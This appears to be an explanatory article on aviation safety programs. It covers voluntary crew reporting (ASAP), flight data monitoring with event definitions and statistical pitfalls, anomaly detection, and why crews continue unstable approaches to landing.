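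The audit stemmed from a fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, on January 16, 2006. Two pilots were running up an engine so that a contract mechanic could look for an oil leak, and the mechanic was killed. The pilots filed ASAP reports within 24 hours, and the committee accepted them. The FAA's representative on that committee, who had previously flown for the same airline, received the reports only at the meeting, seven days after the accident, while the other two members had them immediately. When another inspector complained about the decision, the representative gave a copy of the complaint to the airline and the union. Other mechanics involved in the accident also made a request, but the committee that handled it turned it down.

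The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, because investigators look into them anyway and a report would add little. The FAA refused, saying that employees might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with investigators, and that a committee could act sooner. The 2020 circular still does not exclude accidents. The auditors were probably right that ASAP reports on accidents reveal less than reports on events nobody else noticed. But if the FAA excluded accidents, a pilot's protection would depend on luck, because the same mistake would be covered only if nobody got hurt. The conflict of interest in the El Paso case is harder to defend, and the FAA agreed to train its committee members to be impartial.

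The auditors also criticized the follow-up to the meetings. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed only three safety improvements and gave no information about the other reports. Many reports may describe the same problem or need only a word with the pilot, so the small number of improvements matters less than the missing information. Without it, nobody outside the airline could look for patterns in the other reports.

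Employees reported some problems, such as altitude deviations and missed checklist items, quarter after quarter. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General took this as a sign that a program was not working. That may have been right, but every airline will have some altitude deviations, and employees will report more of them if they trust the program. To judge a fix, the committee needs to know how often the problem occurs per flight, which it cannot learn from reports alone.

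### Why employees hold back

By the start of 2011, 62 of the 94 US airlines in the main regulatory category had an ASAP, according to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). When the FAA asked them what made running one difficult, the most common answer, given 19 times out of about 91, was that employees feared reprisal or lacked trust. Cost and effort came second with nine. Airlines answered in their own words and could give several reasons, so these numbers do not show what share of airlines had each problem. The answers also came from managers, who can only guess why an employee did not file a report.

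The rules give employees some reasons to stay silent. A report may expose a colleague who would have preferred to say nothing and must then file one too or face an investigation. If a report reveals a problem with a pilot's medical fitness, the committee must immediately tell an FAA flight surgeon, so pilots may leave out a health problem even when it helps explain a mistake. Two answers in the 2011 survey concerned how hard it is to keep reporters anonymous at a small airline, where removing a name achieves little if everyone knows who was flying.

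Reporting can also be difficult because memories fade quickly and some employees have only a shared computer at work. American Institutes for Research recommends a secure form that people can fill in at home, with details such as the flight number already entered.

Most of the other remedies are meant to show employees that the program keeps its promises and gets results. The FAA wants each person who files an accepted report to hear the outcome, and wants airlines to publish what they have learned. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* from the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs ASAPs for smaller operators for a fee, also urges operators to share the committee's recommendations with employees. American Institutes for Research suggests that committee members jointly train employees, so that pilots see the company, the union and the FAA in agreement.

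It is hard to tell how well a crew reporting program works. When the FAA stopped issuing warning notices and letters of correction for accepted reports, it expected reporting to rise. But a rise could come from crews' greater trust, more flights or more mistakes, and nobody knows how many events go unreported.

### Reports filed for protection

Some employees report mainly because they expect to be caught. A pilot who hears the controller's tone of voice after an altitude deviation knows that a record exists, so filing is the obvious choice. In four answers to the 2011 survey, respondents said it was a struggle to distinguish a non-punitive program from a "get out of jail free card", and one respondent complained that the FAA accepted worthless reports for fear of losing participants. In the FAA's reviews of pilot committees, five of ten committees in 2005 said outsiders saw the process as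 a giveaway, as did two of twelve in 2006 and one of four in 2007.

The 2009 audit found the same attitude among some FAA, airline and union representatives. Pilots at one airline objected even when committee members asked for more information about an event. Members were also reluctant to recommend corrective action on sole-source reports because they worried that employees would stop filing.

Even under the 2002 rules, employees lost their protection if they did not complete the corrective action. The 2020 circular also allows committees to exclude repeat violations, whereas the 2002 rules accepted repeat reports if they met the other criteria. The power to exclude gives committees some leverage over careless pilots, but it may discourage pilots from reporting an honest mistake they have made before, which is when the airline most needs to know that the first remedy failed.

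A report made for selfish reasons can still be useful. In the invented case, the radar record shows that the jet descended too far, and the captain's report leads the committee to the gate call. The reporter's motive matters less than whether the committee asks enough questions to get more than a bare confession.

### More reports than inspectors can handle

Another problem was that the FAA's resources were not growing with the number of programs, as the agency acknowledged. By December 2018 there were more than 600 agreements and over 100,000 reports a year, according to the FAA (2018). The agency expected still more reports as trust increased and outside firms recruited smaller operators.

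The airline with 310 reports in a quarter received about 24 a week. To spend ten minutes on each report, its committee would have needed to meet for four hours every week, not counting any interviews or research.

The FAA responded by letting its inspectors skip meetings where the reports involve no apparent violation and no medical or qualification issue. Under the 2018 notice, the program also had to be at least six months old, and the local FAA office had to judge that the airline had a strong safety culture. The inspector still reads every report before the meeting and reviews the outcomes afterwards.

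This saves time on the reports that carry the least legal risk, but they aren't necessarily the least important for safety. A crew nearly misled by a confusing runway sign has broken no rule, yet an inspector who had heard the discussion might have recognized the same problem from another airline. American Institutes for Research suggests taking the highest-risk reports first, whether or not they involve a violation. This works only if someone has assessed the risk before the meeting and the members agree with the assessment.

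The FAA did not say how long reports were waiting, so it is unclear whether optional attendance has shortened the queue. Delay is bad for safety as well as for the person waiting, because other crews keep flying the same arrival until the committee gets to the report.

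## Turning flight recordings into events

Unlike crew reports, which a committee can read in full, if slowly, the data an aircraft records is too much for anyone to read. In 2004 the FAA estimated that one digital aircraft produced about 7.2 megabytes of FOQA data a day, and newer aircraft record far more. An Airbus A350 has as many as 400,000 data parameters, according to ALPA's *Extending the Wingspan of Data* (2024), an article by a NASA research team. Software therefore has to pick out the few seconds that need a person's attention. Advisory Circular 120-82, which the FAA issued in 2004 and still lists as active, describes how an airline can set this up.

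### From the sensor to the analyst

Sensors measure the aircraft's speed, height, attitude, control positions and engine power. An acquisition unit collects these values, most of them once a second, and passes them to the quick access recorder, which stores them on a memory card or similar medium that mechanics can easily remove.

Errors can begin at the sensor. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), a guide by a voluntary forum of European operators, describes values that briefly jump to impossible levels, freeze partway through a flight, or stay wrong by a constant amount. Even working sensors have a limited range. Airspeed readings are usually invalid below 40 knots, and a radio altimeter usually stops working above 2,500 feet. The recorder may also store values from only one side of the cockpit, so the recording may not match what the pilot flying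 could see.

The FAA considers getting the data off the aircraft one of the most laborious and costly parts of a program. Mechanics typically swap the card during a scheduled check, every 3 to 20 days, and mail it or upload its contents. Wireless transmission avoids this work. Cards can fill up or go missing, so the UK government's *RA1208 Issue 2*, a rule for military aircraft, calls for tracking downloads to detect losses and delays. EOFDM advises collecting data from at least 80% of flights. The missing flights still matter if they have something in common. For example, if most of the lost cards come from one remote base, the airline will know little about how its crews fly there.

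Software then decodes the recording from binary data into feet, knots and degrees, using a map of where each value is stored. A mistake in the map can corrupt the data from every flight without anyone noticing. A zero may mean "on the ground" on one aircraft and "airborne" on another. A value labeled "flap position" may describe the flaps themselves or the handle in the cockpit. The software also divides the recording into flights and phases of flight. If it recognizes a flight only once the aircraft is airborne, it will miss rejected takeoffs.

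Next, the software compares the decoded values with the airline's event definitions and lists apparent exceedance events. An analyst checks whether each one really happened. The FAA's sample plan allows seven business days for this from when the data reach the office. After that, the airline permanently de-identifies the data. If the card stayed on board for 20 days, a pilot called within the deadline could still be trying to remember a landing from a month ago.

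A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots reviews the valid events and trends, once a month in the sample plan. If the team needs to know more about a flight, the gatekeeper contacts the crew. The team can easily blame pilots for events they did not cause. Many exceedances result from unusual weather or even the aircraft's design, according to a discussion of flight data monitoring in China in *Aviation Safety Risk Analysis and Flight Technology Assessment Issues* (2023). Flight recordings also leave out much of what a crew had to deal with, such as visibility, other traffic and controllers' instructions.

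The last stage is corrective action. *CAP 739* (2013), a handbook from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes an airline that routinely analyzed go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one, the crew raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after selecting the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to its next simulator checks, which showed crews how easily they could forget the gear if the other pilot missed the "positive climb" callout. The handbook advises airlines to keep monitoring the original problem after such a change and to look for new hazards around it, because a remedy can move a risk somewhere else.

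The FAA expects three to six months to pass between an airline's first recordings and the official start of its program. It warns that checking the data tends to take much longer than people anticipate.

### Writing an event definition

The FAA's sample plan lists events with the numbers left blank, because the right values depend on the aircraft and the airline's procedures. Its entry for a high descent rate describes an aircraft descending faster than *x* feet per minute for *x* seconds between two heights. The example below shows how an airline might complete the entry. The 1,000-foot limit is the FAA's example, and the other numbers are illustrative.

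| Part of the definition | High descent rate on approach |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Vertical speed, height above touchdown |
| Phase of flight | Approach, between 1,000 and 300 feet above touchdown |
| Threshold | Descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute |
| Duration | At least three consecutive readings, one second apart |
| Severity | Low above 1,000, medium above 1,300, high above 1,600 feet per minute |
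| Saved with the event | Airspeed, flap and gear position, weight, airport and runway |

No sensor measures height above touchdown. The software calculates it after the landing, from the elevation at which the aircraft touched down.

The duration requirement filters out gusts and faulty readings. If four successive readings are 980, 1,040, 1,060 and 990 feet per minute, only two are above the limit, so there is no event. Readings of 1,020, 1,080, 1,110 and 1,050 produce a low-severity event. On an aircraft that records vertical speed only every four seconds, this definition would miss most short exceedances. Researchers sometimes use distance for the same purpose. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) uses one nautical mile of flight on either side of the 1,000-foot point to determine whether an aircraft was too fast there.

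One threshold may not suit every airport. At a groundspeed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a normal three-degree approach path descends at about 740 feet per minute. On a four-degree path it descends at about 990, so a crew flying correctly would trigger the descent-rate event in a light tailwind. UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* notes that software can apply different rules at different airports, such as noise-sensitive ones with steeper approaches.

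Severity levels help an airline decide how much work an event is worth. EOFDM gives an example with four:

- **Level 0** is a departure from procedure or accepted practice, such as briefly exceeding the recommended descent rate. The airline watches the trend.
- **Level 1** means the flight approached or passed a main safeguard, as when the terrain warning system sounds a "sink rate" alert. The airline should have a plan to reduce these events.
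- **Level 2** means that little more than the last safeguard remained, as with a "pull up" alert. The airline looks for the root cause of each event.
- **Level 3** means the thing everyone wanted to avoid has happened, such as a near collision with the ground. The airline carries out a full investigation.

These levels describe how extreme the recorded values were, and EOFDM stresses that a severe event does not necessarily involve a high risk. A less severe event can also involve a high risk. The UK CAA gives the example of a hurried approach and long landing that ended safely only because braking on that runway was good.

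### A false event

An exceedance can be accurate without indicating a safety problem. On an instrument approach, a radio beam called the localizer marks the runway's centerline, and the recorder stores how far the aircraft is from it. Suppose a crew is following the localizer for the left of two parallel runways when the controller clears them to land on the right one. They sidestep to the right runway and land normally, but their receiver is still tuned to the left runway's localizer. The recording therefore contains a large localizer deviation close to the ground, as it would if the aircraft had drifted badly off course. The FAA uses this maneuver to explain why events need validation.

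An analyst can compare the landing position with a runway map and reject the event. A rule that automatically ignored localizer deviations whenever the aircraft landed on a parallel runway would also hide cases where the crew lined up with the wrong runway by mistake, which the airline would want to know about. An instructed runway change and a mistake leave much the same flight recording, because it does not include what the controller told the crew. To be sure which occurred, the analyst needs the radio recording, a crew report or a call from the gatekeeper.

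### Measuring every flight

Event detection leaves out every flight that stays within the limit, even narrowly. Routine operational measurements, such as the highest descent rate below 1,000 feet, cover those flights too. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists both exceedance detection and these measurements as techniques that airlines should use.

The measurements can reveal a change much sooner than events can. Suppose the highest descent rate on each flight follows a bell curve with an average of 780 feet per minute and a standard deviation of 80. About 3 flights in 1,000 will then exceed 1,000 feet per minute, the same rate as at the imaginary airline with 1,500 steep descents in 500,000 flights. Now suppose a new arrival procedure at one airport raises the average there to 820. The event rate at that airport will quadruple to about 12 per 1,000, but the airline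 should still expect only about one event in the first 100 flights, too few to notice. The average of those 100 flights has a standard error of only 8 feet per minute, so a rise of 40 would be easy to detect.

The stored measurements also help to explain events. For example, they may show that a cluster of heavy-braking events at one airport reflects a short runway, where everyone brakes hard, rather than poor technique. If the airline later changes the limit that defines an event, it can apply the new limit to the stored measurements and keep its trend intact. With only a count of events, it can't tell how many old flights would have met the new definition. The FAA warns that mixing old and new definitions can make trends less useful, and Oman CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist* (2026) asks airlines to document and approve every change.

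### When one airport stands out

Suppose a fleet has 120 events of one kind in 10,000 approaches, or 12 per 1,000. One airport accounts for 14 of them in 400 approaches. At the fleet's average rate it would have had 4.8, so its rate is almost three times the average.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. With an expected count of 4.8, the chance of 14 or more is

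$$P(X \ge 14) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{13} \frac{e^{-4.8}\,4.8^{k}}{k!} \approx 0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000. If the analyst had set out to check this one airport for this one event, that would be strong evidence of a problem.

But the software checks every kind of event at every airport, which makes 5,000 combinations for an airline that tracks 50 kinds at 100 airports. If they all had similar expected counts and nothing was wrong, chance alone would produce two or three signals this strong (5,000 × 0.0005), and the probability of at least one would be about 90%. An analyst who picks the most alarming airport each month will therefore usually have something to investigate, whether or not there is a problem. Real data produce even more false signals because events are not independent, and one windy afternoon could cause six of the 14.

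The airline could demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of one or more false signals across all 5,000 combinations below 5%, it would have to ignore any count under 18. It would then miss an airport with triple the normal rate about 80% of the time.

It is better to treat the 14 events as a reason to check the next 400 approaches, which played no part in raising the suspicion. An airport with a normal event rate has about a 1 in 40 chance of producing ten or more events in that batch, while one with three times the normal rate will do so about nine times out of ten. Waiting is risky if the hazard is serious, so the analyst should examine the 14 flights in the meantime. If they all descended late on the same arrival route, the airline has a likely cause, which it could not have found from the count alone.

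An airline can also miss a problem by grouping its flights too coarsely. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, investigators found that the operator had an unusually high rate of hard landings on Runway 09. The operator had compared airports but not runways, and Bristol as a whole had not stood out. It had also never set a rate of hard landings at which it would act. The UK CAA's handbook now recommends analyzing landings by runway and setting such rates in advance. This is sound advice, but splitting each airport into two runways doubles the number of comparisons and so produces more false signals. Checking signals again on fresh data therefore becomes more important as an airline divides its flights more finely.

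### Where to set the limit

A lower limit catches more precursors but creates more work. In the descent-rate example, lowering the limit from 1,000 to 900 feet per minute would raise the imaginary airline's yearly total from about 1,500 events to about 33,000. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 2,800 hours instead of 125. Severity levels partly solve this problem because software can count the mild events while analysts examine only the severe ones.

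Airlines take many limits from the flight manual and their own procedures. Pilots already know them, and nobody has to argue about where they came from. But these limits measure compliance, which is only loosely related to danger. For example, EOFDM points out that landing too fast on a runway much longer than the aircraft needs poses no immediate risk.

An airline can instead derive an event from the accident it wants to prevent. To find landings that might have ended in an overrun, software can compare the aircraft's speed after touchdown with the length of runway left. This catches dangerous landings whatever their cause, though an analyst then has to work out whether the crew touched down too far along or braked too late. It also misses a crew that habitually lands fast on long runways, until they land on a short one. EOFDM recommends starting with a few broad events of this kind and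 gradually adding narrower ones for particular deviations. Using both makes sense, as long as the airline doesn't treat every procedural deviation as a near accident.

If no procedure sets a limit, EOFDM suggests looking at the spread of values on ordinary flights. This is practical, but a limit set to flag the most extreme 1% of flights will flag 1% however safe the operation is, and whatever most crews do will count as acceptable.

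An event's threshold also affects how early it gives a warning. If the manufacturer's limit for a hard landing is 2.1 g, an event set at that value detects landings after which the aircraft needs an inspection. Setting it somewhat lower also detects landings that came close, so the airline can act before one exceeds the limit.

False alarms are easy to count because analysts see each one, but an airline has to search for the precursors it missed. EOFDM suggests testing a new event on flights that crews or mechanics have already reported, to see whether the software finds them. It also suggests collecting flights that should not trigger the event, including ones with maneuvers that might set it off by mistake. For localizer deviations, these would include sidesteps. Airlines that buy ready-made events also need these tests, since nobody certifies flight data monitoring software.

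### Looking for unusual flights without limits

Event detection finds only the events that someone has defined in advance. Anomaly detection software instead uses machine learning to learn from thousands of flights what is typical, then ranks flights by how much they differ from it. Some methods group similar flights and pick out those that fit no group. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such method.

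*Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) tested three methods on 20,000 airline flights that nobody had labeled as normal or abnormal. All the flights were by one aircraft type landing at one airport, so that differences between aircraft or airports would not show up as anomalies. The data included sensor readings and 18 on/off values related to cockpit switches. Among the 100 flights that each method ranked as most unusual, the researchers listed 30 anomalies for one method, 21 for another and 14 for the third.

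Many of these were high approach speeds, high descent rates and bounced landings, which are already on the FAA's sample list of events, though the software found them without being programmed to look for them. The more useful discoveries were those an ordinary event set could easily miss, such as late landing gear retraction and unusual sequences of switch changes. Switch changes accounted for 15 of the 21 anomalies found by one method. However, the researchers listed nothing for most of the top-ranked flights.

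More recent work on drones suggests that preset rules and machine learning complement each other. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combined rule-checking with unsupervised learning, which needs no labeled examples. Together they detected an average of 93.84% of anomalies, and over 96% for five of the faults. The learning component did much better than the rules on simulated faults in the actuators, which drive a drone's moving parts. In another test, the rules caught almost all the anomalies, while the learning component missed some that occurred while the drone was contending with wind.

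The learning component alone had a false positive rate of 0.58%, which would still be a burden for a large airline. If 0.58% of 500,000 flights a year produced a false alarm, analysts would have 2,900 false alarms to reject. The researchers could calculate a detection rate because they knew which faults were present. An airline searching for unknown hazards can't tell what share of them it has found.

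Experts therefore have to decide which anomalies matter. In a paper for MITRE, *Advancing Towards Automatic Detection of Safety Events*, Szurgyi (2021) warned that current methods can find more anomalies in aviation data than people can vet, and that many have nothing to do with safety. The NASA team writing for ALPA described a way to save experts' time. Software finds the anomalies and removes those that represent known problems, and pilots label the rest as operationally significant or as false alarms. The software shows pilots the flights whose labels will improve it most, then uses those labels to sort new flights.

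Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a report on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, suggests that better models could reduce false alarms and alert fatigue. It also warns that a model may learn to filter out deviations that matter, and that one developed for a particular airport may not work at another. A more basic problem is that unusual and dangerous are different things. If half of an airline's crews skip the same check, a search for unusual flights will miss it because skipping the check is normal. A limit based on the procedure would catch it, provided that the check leaves a trace in the data.

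### Whether monitoring changes how crews fly

Airlines with long experience of flight data monitoring are convinced that it works. An ICAO official told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2004 that some of these airlines called it the best safety program they had ever had. The FAA's circular says airlines agree that it has prevented serious incidents and accidents, but that putting a dollar value on accidents that never happened is "almost impossible". Event rates are easier to measure, and the question is whether monitoring lowers them.

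The best evidence is probably still the bulletin study by Lowe and colleagues, in which all seven significant changes in event rates were decreases. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, the chance of seven decreases would have been 1 in 128. But the bulletins followed recent increases, so decreases were more likely from the start.

A before-and-after comparison could be misleading for the airport with 14 events. If its true rate matches the fleet's and the high count was luck, it would have about five events over the next 400 approaches whether or not the airline warned crews. An airline that sent a warning could then report a 66% reduction that the warning did not cause. Managers will see more of this false improvement if they carefully direct their remedies at the worst results.

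Other changes can have the same effect. The airline may have revised the event definition, replaced an older aircraft type or compared a stormy winter with a calm summer. Pilots may also learn to stay just inside the limit without flying more safely, which would lower the event count but leave the average descent rate unchanged. Routine measurements can reveal this, because descent rates would cluster just below 1,000 feet per minute.

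A large airline could run a fairer test without much difficulty. It could introduce new training at a randomly chosen half of its crew bases, then at the other half six months later, using the same event definition throughout. If the event rate fell first at the bases that trained first, and the average moved with it, luck and weather would be much less plausible explanations.

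## Unstable approaches that continue to landing

A crew can usually tell from the instruments when an approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too high, off course or not set up for landing. The airline's rules require the crew to go around instead of landing, but flight data monitoring has shown that crews nearly always land anyway.

### What makes an approach stable

In 2000 the Flight Safety Foundation published guidelines telling crews to go around immediately if an approach became unstable below 1,000 feet in cloud or poor visibility, or below 500 feet in clear conditions. Pilots call these heights gates. Most airlines still use one or the other, according to *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*. The Foundation's task force had found that low, slow approaches mostly ended with the aircraft flying into the ground because the crew had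 misjudged its height. High, fast approaches typically led to a loss of control or a runway excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the end or side.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) proposed updated criteria for the Foundation. The table compares them with the software limits in *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) from Data4Safety, a European data-sharing program. Vref is the reference landing speed for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. A dot is a mark on the cockpit scale that shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

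| Element | Stable, for the crew | Deviation, for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Within one dot of the instrument landing path | More than one dot off for 5 seconds |
| Speed | Vref to 10 knots above it | Over 20 knots above Vref, or over 5 below, for 3 seconds |
| Descent rate | No more than 1,000 feet per minute | Over 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds |
| Configuration | Landing gear and flaps set, speed brakes retracted | Gear or flaps still moving below 1,000 feet |
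| Thrust | Steady, and enough to hold the approach speed | In the lowest 1% for that aircraft and engine for 10 seconds |

The software's limits are looser to reduce false detections. When Data4Safety tested its criteria on about 1.4 million flights, it found that the limit in the earlier sample event definition, 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, produced many of them.

Most airlines' rules require a go-around for a single deviation, but above 500 feet Data4Safety's software normally calls an approach unstable only if at least three criteria fail. Suppose a jet descends through 800 feet in cloud, 25 knots too fast but meeting every other criterion. Under the guidelines from 2000 the crew must go around, yet the approach would not count as unstable in the statistics. Many airlines' own software also allows more deviations than their rules do. Blajev and Curtis asked why pilots should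 worry about a deviation that their managers do not want to hear about.

### What happens in a million approaches

The Foundation set up its go-around project in 2011 to find out why crews ignored the rule. According to Blajev and Curtis, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews continue to landing in 95% to 97% of those. They took these figures from conference papers of 2011 and 2013, one of which drew on cockpit observations. Organizations that had tracked compliance told them privately that for years crews had gone around in 3% to 5% of unstable approaches, though a couple of airlines reported nearly 100%.

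These figures are old, but later articles still repeat the 3%, including Albright's *Go-Around Decision-Making*, which reports on a 2021 briefing. More recent information is patchy. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has passed on an undated IATA notice about a rise in unstable approaches in IATA's pooled flight data.

With 4% of approaches unstable and 97% of those continued, a million approaches would turn out like this:

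| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Stable approach | 960,000 |
| Unstable approach, crew goes around | 1,200 |
| Unstable approach, crew continues to landing | 38,800 |
| Accident involving an unstable approach | About 0.13 |

The last row is a rough estimate. Kaya, St-Laurent and colleagues cite IATA figures for 2012 to 2016, when 61% of accidents happened during approach and landing and 16% of those involved an unstable approach. Applying these shares to IATA's 2025 rate of 1.32 accidents of all types per million flights implies about one accident for every 300,000 unstable approaches that crews continue.

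The true share could be higher. According to Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches*, the Foundation's task force found that unstable approaches were a causal factor in 66% of 76 accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. Using 66% instead of 16% gives one accident in about 73,000. Even if every accident in 2025 had followed an unstable approach, the figure would be one in 29,000.

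A pilot who flies 500 approaches a year for 30 years would therefore land from about 580 unstable ones, with roughly a 1 in 500 chance that at least one ended in an accident. Going by experience alone, that pilot could reasonably conclude that continuing is safe. Managers get little more warning, because the imaginary airline with 500,000 flights a year would have over 19,000 of these landings annually but only one such accident in about 15 years. Blajev and Curtis call the result the "normalization of deviance", a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It means that people come to accept a departure from the rules as normal.

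Blajev and Curtis report that 52% of landing excursions followed stable approaches, which leaves 48% that followed unstable ones. If only 4% of approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is over 20 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. The IATA shares give a ratio of about five for approach and landing accidents in general. Both ratios may be too high, since investigators who know that a flight crashed may be more willing than monitoring software to call its approach unstable, but only a very large bias would remove the difference altogether. Some people still doubt that unstable approaches matter much. A reader's comment on OPSGROUP, a flight operations website, cites a 2001 Boeing study as evidence against the link with runway excursions.

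### Why crews continue

The Presage Group, the consultancy where Curtis works, ran an online survey of 2,340 pilots around the world. Each described either their last go-around or their last landing from an unstable approach. If a pilot had done both in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about.

The pilots who recalled a landing rated the risk at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who recalled a go-around. Fewer than half of the landing group had discussed going around, and the group named their own experience as the strongest influence on the decision. Many regretted landing, and they agreed much more than the go-around group that they should have decided differently.

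Across the whole sample, 56% of pilots who recalled a go-around said someone had prompted the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who recalled a landing. Fear of being reprimanded for going around does not seem to explain much of why crews land instead. Only 3% to 7% of pilots in each group said their airline reprimanded crews for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for flying unstable approaches.

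Blajev and Curtis conclude that the crews who continued were less aware of their situation, but the survey can't establish this. It randomly assigned pilots to recall either a continued approach or a go-around, but the crews themselves had chosen which to do. Conditions were also worse in the go-around group, where 20% reported wind shear and 12% a contaminated runway, such as a wet or icy one, compared with 13% and 6% in the group that continued. Crews who continued may have reported less risk partly because they faced less, and partly because they knew by then that they had landed safely. The two randomly assigned groups also made up 16% and 36% of the sample, so either the odds of assignment were uneven or many pilots asked about a go-around dropped out.

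The survey is better evidence of what pilots think of the rule. Pilots were asked when they personally would go around. They said an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and descent rate until about 500 feet. They were much less tolerant when braking conditions were poor.

A second survey covered 128 airline managers. Those who offered a figure estimated, on average, that crews went around after 20% of unstable approaches across the industry and 34% at their own airline. Managers who reported a rate from their company's flight data gave an average of 44%. Blajev and Curtis suspect that most of these numbers are wrong. Some may be right, because software that flags only the worst approaches leaves out many of the mild ones that crews continue. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened the survey finished it, so the sample may not be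 typical.

### Enforcing the rule or changing it

Some in the industry want crews to follow the existing criteria more closely. AVweb's *NBAA* (2026) reports that the safety director of the National Business Aviation Association called for "strict adherence" in a review of 40 business aviation accidents and incidents from early 2026. With a fixed rule, crews don't have to judge the risk when they are busiest and may already have misjudged it. The 97% of crews who continue to land also include those in the most danger.

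Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent up to 54% of all accidents. The figure appears to be the 65% of accidents that occur on approach and landing multiplied by 83%, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented. If so, the estimate assumes that the other approach and landing accidents are just as preventable. It also leaves out any accidents that the extra go-arounds would cause.

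More go-arounds could bring significant risks. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around once in every 340 approaches. If every crew with an unstable approach had done so, there would have been about 14 times as many go-arounds. A short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years, so most pilots get little practice. The crew has to add power, control the climb, retract the flaps and gear, and avoid other traffic, often while a controller gives new instructions. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Accidents during go-arounds are rarer than approach and landing accidents, but each kills more people on average.

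If the estimate of one accident per 300,000 continued approaches is right, going around from every unstable approach would reduce accidents only if fewer than one in 300,000 go-arounds ended in an accident. With the older 66% share, the break-even point would be one in 73,000. Blajev and Curtis do not know how the two risks compare and list the question as future work. Strict enforcement might not produce 14 times as many go-arounds, though, because crews would probably take more care to be stable in time if they knew they would otherwise have to go around.

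Others think that a rule crews almost always break is a bad rule. One Flight Safety Foundation article gives the example of an approach on which only one value is off, and it is already moving toward the correct number. This often happens with speed. With gear and flaps down, a typical jet loses about 15 knots per nautical mile, so it can be 25 knots too fast at 1,000 feet and at the right speed by 500 feet.

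Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed three gates, or heights at which the crew checks the approach. The crew should have the gear and flaps set by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500, but must go around only if still unstable at 300 feet or below. To check that 300 feet leaves enough room, they considered an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines at idle. Certification rules allow eight seconds for the engines to reach the required power, and the aircraft would lose 200 feet in that time if it kept descending at the same rate.

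The lower gate, which lets crews continue to 300 feet, could lead them to decide on a go-around later, with less time to prepare. In a review of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports, crews had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The cases were not a random sample, but the concern is reasonable, and the Foundation's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new guidelines.

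Airlines could also let the rule vary with conditions. The report gives the example of a rule that requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. The crew could agree beforehand to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, but not on a short, slippery one. This fits what pilots said about braking conditions, and the crew would not have to make the decision in the last busy seconds before touchdown.

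A lower gate is easiest to justify for small speed errors in good conditions. Whatever gate an airline chooses, its monitoring should use the same limits as its cockpit rule, and someone should follow up every breach without punishing the crew, or pilots will learn that the new rule is optional too.

### What airlines have tried

Several airlines had changed their limits by the time of the go-around criteria paper. Lowering the gate, the height by which an approach must be stable, can improve an airline's compliance rate without making any landing safer. If 30,000 of the 40,000 unstable approaches in the table became stable by 300 feet, moving the mandatory gate there would eliminate 75% of the cases that require a go-around, even if every crew flew as before. An airline that changes its gate should therefore also track where and how fast its aircraft touch down.

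On every approach, the pilot who is not flying calls out at each gate whether the aircraft is stable. If pilots spoke up only when something was wrong, silence could mean that all is well, that the other pilot has missed the problem or that a junior first officer is afraid to challenge the captain. But Aviation Week describes the "500, stable" call as almost automatic, even on approaches that are not really stable. Blajev and Curtis suggest naming the problem, for example "flaps", and repeating it until the crew fixes it. They think automatic alerts could work even better. One Honeywell system monitors the approach angle, speed and flaps, and warns "Unstable, Unstable" by 300 feet.

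Under a non-punitive go-around policy, an airline promises not to punish crews for going around. Such policies are worth having, but the survey suggests that few airlines were punishing go-arounds anyway, so the promise alone is unlikely to change much.

**Feedback from flight data.** The best figures come from a shared monitoring program for business jets, in which the rate of unstable approach events fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The rate reached its lowest level yet in 2011, but Darby (2013) reports continuing concern that crews were not going around when they should. Feedback may therefore have helped pilots fly better approaches without changing what they did after a bad one. It is uncertain whether feedback caused the drop, because the program was growing and the operators that joined later may already have had lower rates.

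The couple of airlines with nearly 100% compliance would be more instructive, but they spoke off the record, and Blajev and Curtis do not describe how the airlines achieved it.

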